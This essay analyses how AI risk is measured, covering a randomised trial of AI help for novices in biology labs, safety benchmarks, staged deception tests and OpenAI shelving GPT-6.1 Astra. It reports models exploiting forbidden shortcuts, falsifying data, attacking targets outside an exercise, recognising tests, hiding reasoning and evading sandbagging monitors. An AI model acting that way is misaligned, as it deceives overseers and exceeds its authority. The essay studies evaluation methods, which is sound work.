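In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models scored up to 60% higher than biologists with PhDs on its open-ended questions. Lack of expertise is one of the main things that stop most people from doing dangerous laboratory work, so a novice may be able to do it with the help of a model that has that expertise.

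Benchmark scores support only the first part of this argument. They estimate what a model can write down, but the danger depends on how much the model helps people in a laboratory, which has to be measured in a trial on people.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for up to 156 hours, using safe materials, on five tasks that represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site supplied the equipment but no instructions. The AI group could use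 any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
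| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people did with AI and five did without it (one-sided P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

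None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either, but some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at this task with AI and 63% without it (P = 0.025), although this was one of many comparisons.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A person who gets far through a task counts at every step along the way, so these 21 leads are not separate pieces of evidence. In the DNA task, the AI group led at every step except the last, where it was slightly behind. Progress through the early steps is therefore only a proxy for completing the task.

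### What nine completions can exclude

With only nine completions, the ratio of the two groups' completion rates is very uncertain. The best estimate is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher rate.

The result is more informative about absolute success rates than about the relative effect of AI. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the tasks, which is consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 13%. By a rough calculation, the difference between the groups could be anything from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to 7 points in favour of AI. The trial therefore shows that mid-2025 models did not enable even a quarter of novices to complete these tasks in eight weeks. It does not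 rule out that AI doubled a low success rate, which could matter if many people tried.

Active Site planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised completion to about 12%. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

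Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to gain precision. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a similar task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. The added precision depends on assuming that the tasks have something in common, and they chose this analysis after seeing the results.

### Larger effects on computer-based tasks

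A study of computer-based work published in the same month found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tests and allowed them up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with the internet alone. Another 47 people with scientific and programming experience mostly did one coding or design task each.

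Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, or 3.4 times. On a virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which probably makes the novices look better by comparison.

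The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect on written laboratory plans. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as almost five times more likely, but the change in probability depends on the starting rate. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10% success rate to about 34%, and a 40% success rate to about 76%, which is not quite double.

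The laboratory trial and the computer-based study used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models do not explain the difference. One reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues measured people's performance with benchmark questions. A model that answers such questions well can supply the answer, and the person only has to recognise and submit it. The study is therefore a good test of whether novices can get knowledge out of a model, but not of whether they can use it in a laboratory.

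A large effect on planning can be consistent with the laboratory result, as an invented example shows. Suppose a novice needs both a sound plan and practical skill, and 10% of novices have the skill. If AI raises the share with a sound plan from 20% to 60%, completion triples from 2% to 6%, but a trial with 77 people in each group would usually be too small to detect this. If 80% of the internet group can find a sound plan given enough time, completion would rise only from 8% to 10% even if AI gave everyone a sound plan. Active Site's participants had far more time than those in the computer-based study, so the internet group had a better chance to catch up.

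Poor advice was also part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

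The people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work, so correct advice might not have given the others the same success rate. But the reanalysis makes it harder to attribute the disappointing result entirely to a lack of hands-on skill. This matters for newer models because better advice can prevent planning mistakes more easily than it can improve hands-on skill.

### What forecasters expected

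Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

| | Internet alone | With AI |
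|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists made the largest errors, mainly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed at all. In relative terms, the virologists expected AI to help less than the superforecasters did. They predicted an increase of a third, while the superforecasters predicted a doubling.

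The trial contradicts the forecast of 27% with AI, which is well above the upper limit of about 13%. It does not clearly contradict the expected ratio, because an increase from 12% to 27% is a factor of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval. Someone who predicted that AI would roughly double a novice's chances could reasonably still believe this while accepting that the chances are low.

The forecasters also estimated the risk that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

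They then considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. Unlike kidney researchers, they had no past trials connecting the proxy to the outcome, because nobody can run trials that count outbreaks. The forecasts show how much weight informed people would give to a trial result, but not whether that weight is right.

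### Regular trials to validate benchmarks

Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, argues in his post for METR that benchmarks were most useful when models did worse than experts, because a low score was a good reason to think that a model added little danger. Now that models outscore experts on most of these tests, a high score does not show whether a model adds much danger. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks.

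To help developers interpret those scores, Righetti proposes the six-monthly trials described earlier. If more novices completed the tasks as scores rose, developers would have reason to treat a further rise in scores as a warning.

Righetti estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. A benchmark is cheaper to run again, but this advantage shrinks if it becomes too easy for new models within months. Staffing the trial was harder than funding it, since four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. Righetti expects later trials to be quicker and suggests that a continuous trial could recruit new participants as new models appear.

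The proposal depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than its scores suggested, the developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model it still controls, but it cannot recall one whose parameters people have already downloaded. Righetti also accepts that six months may be too long to wait if the possible harm is severe enough.

Two trials a year would also provide evidence slowly. Four years would produce eight results, as many as in the invented blood pressure example, but each would be far less precise if completion stayed near 6%. Measuring partial progress would give clearer differences between groups, although the DNA task showed that a group can be ahead early without completing the task more often. Researchers would also have to keep running some of the same benchmarks throughout.

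### Whether novices in a trial represent the threat

A trial may understate the risk if its participants use AI badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. A determined person with more than eight weeks might learn to use the models better, and other people might build tools that make the models easier to use.

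It is unclear whether more use of the models would have changed the result. Within the AI group, people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the estimate was imprecise. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt would be, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

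Trials on novices may also miss ways that AI could help trained biologists, who start with practical skills and can recognise bad advice. Righetti wants researchers to start developing trials with experts, including teams working on new designs. Such trials would be harder to staff and supervise, and new designs would have no established result to judge success against.

### Newer models

Evidence about AI and biology goes out of date quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 participants and an exercise by the research organisation RAND. Neither found a significant benefit from AI compared with using the internet for planning biological threats. The later studies that found large effects on written and computer-based tasks used better models, but also different tasks.

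That September 2026 review still relies on the Active Site trial for laboratory work by novices. No randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by early December. Transformer reports that internal studies at the UK AI Security Institute found that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI. That success does not by itself show uplift, because some novices may succeed without AI. In the Active Site trial, 69% of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without it.

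Indirect evidence suggests that newer models would help more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and handle badly written questions better. Nobody has yet shown how many more novices would complete the work because of this better advice.

Developers have begun to test whether models can run a laboratory themselves. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of work on harmless organisms in an advanced facility. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result. If automated laboratories became widely available, novices would need less practical skill, and a trial in which people do everything by hand could miss the danger.

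Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models improve. Righetti gives a 15-percentage-point increase as an example of a result that would change how people view the risk, and a new trial of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. But the forecasters' median prediction is that 7% of novices would succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat, and a trial of that size could not distinguish that result from no effect.

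## Safety scores that lack a reference measure

A trial on novices is slow and imprecise, but it measures how much a model helps people in a laboratory. Most other safety scores measure the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or tells users the truth. These scores are meant to indicate how much harm results when millions of people use the model, but for most of them nobody has a trusted measurement of that harm.

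Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and described the typical score as a proxy of a proxy, because researchers first turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts and then reduce the model's answers to a number. About 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly on a pass or fail rate, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones.

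### Refusals, toxicity and staged deception

A refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. It is a proxy for the harm that people would do with the model's help if it did not refuse. That harm also depends on how often real users make such requests, whether the answers help them, and whether they act on those answers.

Yu and colleagues allow for how common the requests are. They multiply the share of test requests that a model answers by the frequency of similar requests in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Their formula gives these results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, although the paper prints different final figures for violence and sexual content:

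| Type of request | Refused in tests | Share of real queries | Answered, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and abuse | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The model refuses a larger share of sexual requests than of violent ones, but it would still answer about six times as many sexual requests. The calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test prompts, and it covers only what the model writes, not what people do with its answers.

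In one example, Yu and colleagues use a benchmark result to estimate an outcome, the yearly cost of copyright claims against a medium-sized AI service. They multiply the benchmark failure rate (0.6%) by the share of queries that try to get around the safeguards (1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591), which gives about $14,000. If each of the five figures is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 12.

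OpenAI's deployment study seems to be the closest published check of such scores against real use, and the usual test prompts did little better than chance in it. Even that study measured what the model wrote, not whether anyone was harmed.

A toxicity score is usually a program's rating of how abusive a text is, used as a proxy for harm to readers. Yu and colleagues point out that a fall from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve that harm, because the scale is usually unvalidated. Two models could both average 0.2, one because all its replies are slightly rude and the other because one reply in five is vicious. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue more generally that benchmarks assess immediate outputs and miss the later effects on people. Few benchmarks try to connect outputs to those effects. Yu and colleagues mention one exception, MEDFAIR, which links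 fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance.

Total harm also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental health conversations with invented US teenagers. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The burden figures are estimates of exposure, and Yu and colleagues do not claim to know how many teenagers the replies harmed.

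Staged tests of deception put a model in a situation where lying or breaking a rule would help it finish a task. They serve as a proxy for how often the model will mislead people or exceed its authority in real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's release safety report, covers several such tests. In one, models faced very difficult hacking problems for which OpenAI had planted an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. In another, by the testing organisation Apollo Research, models had a chance to falsify research data. OpenAI also had two models continue real coding tasks from its own staff in a simulated workspace, and an AI monitor flagged misbehaviour.

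| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious flags in simulated staff work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Minor flags in simulated staff work | 19.5% | 13.6% |

The staged tests show reductions of 70% or more, while serious flags in simulated work fell by 53% and minor ones by 30%. The rows cover different behaviour, so the gap doesn't prove that staged tests exaggerate progress. But someone who saw only the staged results would probably expect ordinary work to improve more than it did in the simulation. OpenAI says it chose its coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match those in real use.

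Safety scores can also rise simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. Later tests of conduct do not always follow this pattern, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two of them. Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra follows restrictions better than the model before it, but is also its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

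### What zero failures can rule out

Developers often report that a model never failed a test. If the model fails each time with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

With no failures in 10,000 tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. In a billion uses, that rate would mean 300,000 failures. To bring that upper limit down to one failure in a billion uses, a developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure.

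The tests must also be independent. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and failure depends mostly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to that from 100 independent tests than from 10,000, so the limit would be about 3%.

The assumption that the tests resemble real use is harder to justify. Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. This limits the rate to at most 1.5 in 10,000, but only for that task with that explanation. Without the explanation, GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs.

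Tests of similar conduct can give different results. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden target in OpenAI's hacking test. The UK AI Security Institute then gave it simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the model attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs.

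Difficult tests can make the upper limit on the failure rate too high. Suppose a developer picks situations that are 100 times as likely to cause a failure as ordinary use. If the system passed 10,000 of those tests without a failure, the upper limit for ordinary use would be about 3 in a million. But the developer can only learn that the factor is 100 by observing failures in ordinary use, and if failures are rare, there may be none to observe.

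### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change its behaviour. Tests often contain obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Williams and colleagues looked for three signs of awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two of them in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers:

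| Sign | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classes the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions a possible alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor the model | 0.12% | 62–76% |

The top row shows that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, but it doesn't show whether the model does so while working. The other two rows are more direct evidence of that, but they capture only recognition that the model writes down.

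Newer models seem to show more awareness of being tested. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, so only the tests it doesn't recognise are informative. If it passes all 10,000 tests and recognises none, the 95% upper confidence limit on its real failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If it recognises half of them, the limit rises to 6 in 10,000. If it recognises 99.9%, only ten tests are informative and the limit is 26%.

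Creatinine does not have this problem, because taking a blood sample does not change how fast the kidneys filter. Researchers can therefore assume that the relation they find in a study also holds outside it. Blood pressure is a closer parallel, since some patients have higher readings in a clinic than at home. The parallel is limited, though, because these patients are not trying to produce a particular reading, and doctors can compare the clinic reading with a better measurement from a monitor worn for a day.

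Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute noted that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its hacking challenge was a simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it had correctly concluded they were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger. The institute has not yet established how far this explains them.

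Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested did not produce GPT-6 Astra's better results in simulated staff work. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model, much the same reduction as with those tasks included. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than earlier models and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The absence of any mention of a test is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the model has not noticed it.

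### Substitutes for a reference measure

A developer can predict how often common faults will occur and check the prediction after release, as OpenAI did by testing new models on stored conversations. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. If they had reproduced the product perfectly, their worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They also found that the method would have revealed the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to use it, but this was a single, fairly common fault, and they checked for it only afterwards.

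Outsiders can make rougher forecasts with public data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of private ChatGPT data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts still correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time.

Stored conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. For GPT-5.2, the rates of all three signs of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The simulation of staff coding was less convincing. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, although several different models had done that work.

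Incident records show harm that has already happened, including kinds that no tester thought of. OpenAI built its hacking test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved while working on similar problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to find unknown faults from how users respond to an AI's replies.

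Incident rates are hard to calculate from such records. If people report one incident in 100, 50 reports represent 5,000 incidents. A fall to 25 reports could mean safer models, fewer users or less reporting. Users also report only what they notice. A user whom a model has deceived may never find out, whereas a patient whose kidneys fail will almost certainly need a doctor.

Evaluators can also plant a known fault in a model and check whether a test detects it, as a laboratory checks an assay on samples with a known creatinine content. If the test detects only half of the planted faults, and real faults are equally hard to detect, then zero failures in 10,000 tests puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at 6 in 10,000 instead of 3.

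OpenAI has done something similar with GPT-6 Astra. It told the model to do badly on a test without getting caught, and the model evaded monitors designed to detect this. Transformer quotes the company's conclusion that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in training, so catching the model would have been less conclusive than failing to catch it.

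### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

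Neither test has a published record of predicting harm. It can still be reasonable to act on such a score if one mistake costs much more than the other. Let D be the cost of shelving a safe model, H the cost of releasing a harmful one, and p the probability that the model is harmful. Shelving has the lower expected cost when:

p > D / (D + H)

If releasing a harmful model is 20 times as bad as shelving a safe one, a company should shelve a model when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Suppose the company initially puts that probability at 3%, and harmful models are twice as likely as safe ones to fail the test. A failure raises the probability to 5.8%, so the company should shelve the model, even though it is probably safe.

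This argument holds only if the test carries some information about harm. If safe and harmful models fail equally often, the probability that a model is harmful stays at 3% after a failure, and the same losses favour release. If harmful models are better at recognising the test and so fail only half as often as safe ones, a failure lowers the probability to 1.5%. Nobody knows how often harmful models fail OpenAI's tests compared with safe ones. They probably fail more often, because a model that deceives people in a test has at least shown that it will do so in some circumstances. A pass is harder to interpret, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. A failure is therefore a better reason to stop a release than a pass is to approve one.

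Shelving a new model deprives users of whatever it did better and leaves them with an older model that has its own faults. The developer also learns less, because an unreleased model produces no record of real harm or safety. The developer can't use random audits on a suspect model, but could run it on stored conversations to at least see whether the faults also appear in ordinary requests.

The tests may also become less informative after such a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accompanied the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks afterwards. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes the tests that stopped an earlier one, passing is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

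On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company describes this as an aspiration and accepts that such arguments are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. But a written argument would at least let others examine the assumed link between a test score and harm.

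*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) supports the decision but objects that a private company made it. The cost calculation gives this objection some support, because a company bears most of the cost of a delay, while the public would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. If the company counted only a tenth of that harm, H would be twice D instead of 20 times D, and the threshold would rise from about 5% to 33%. Governments face a different problem, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.
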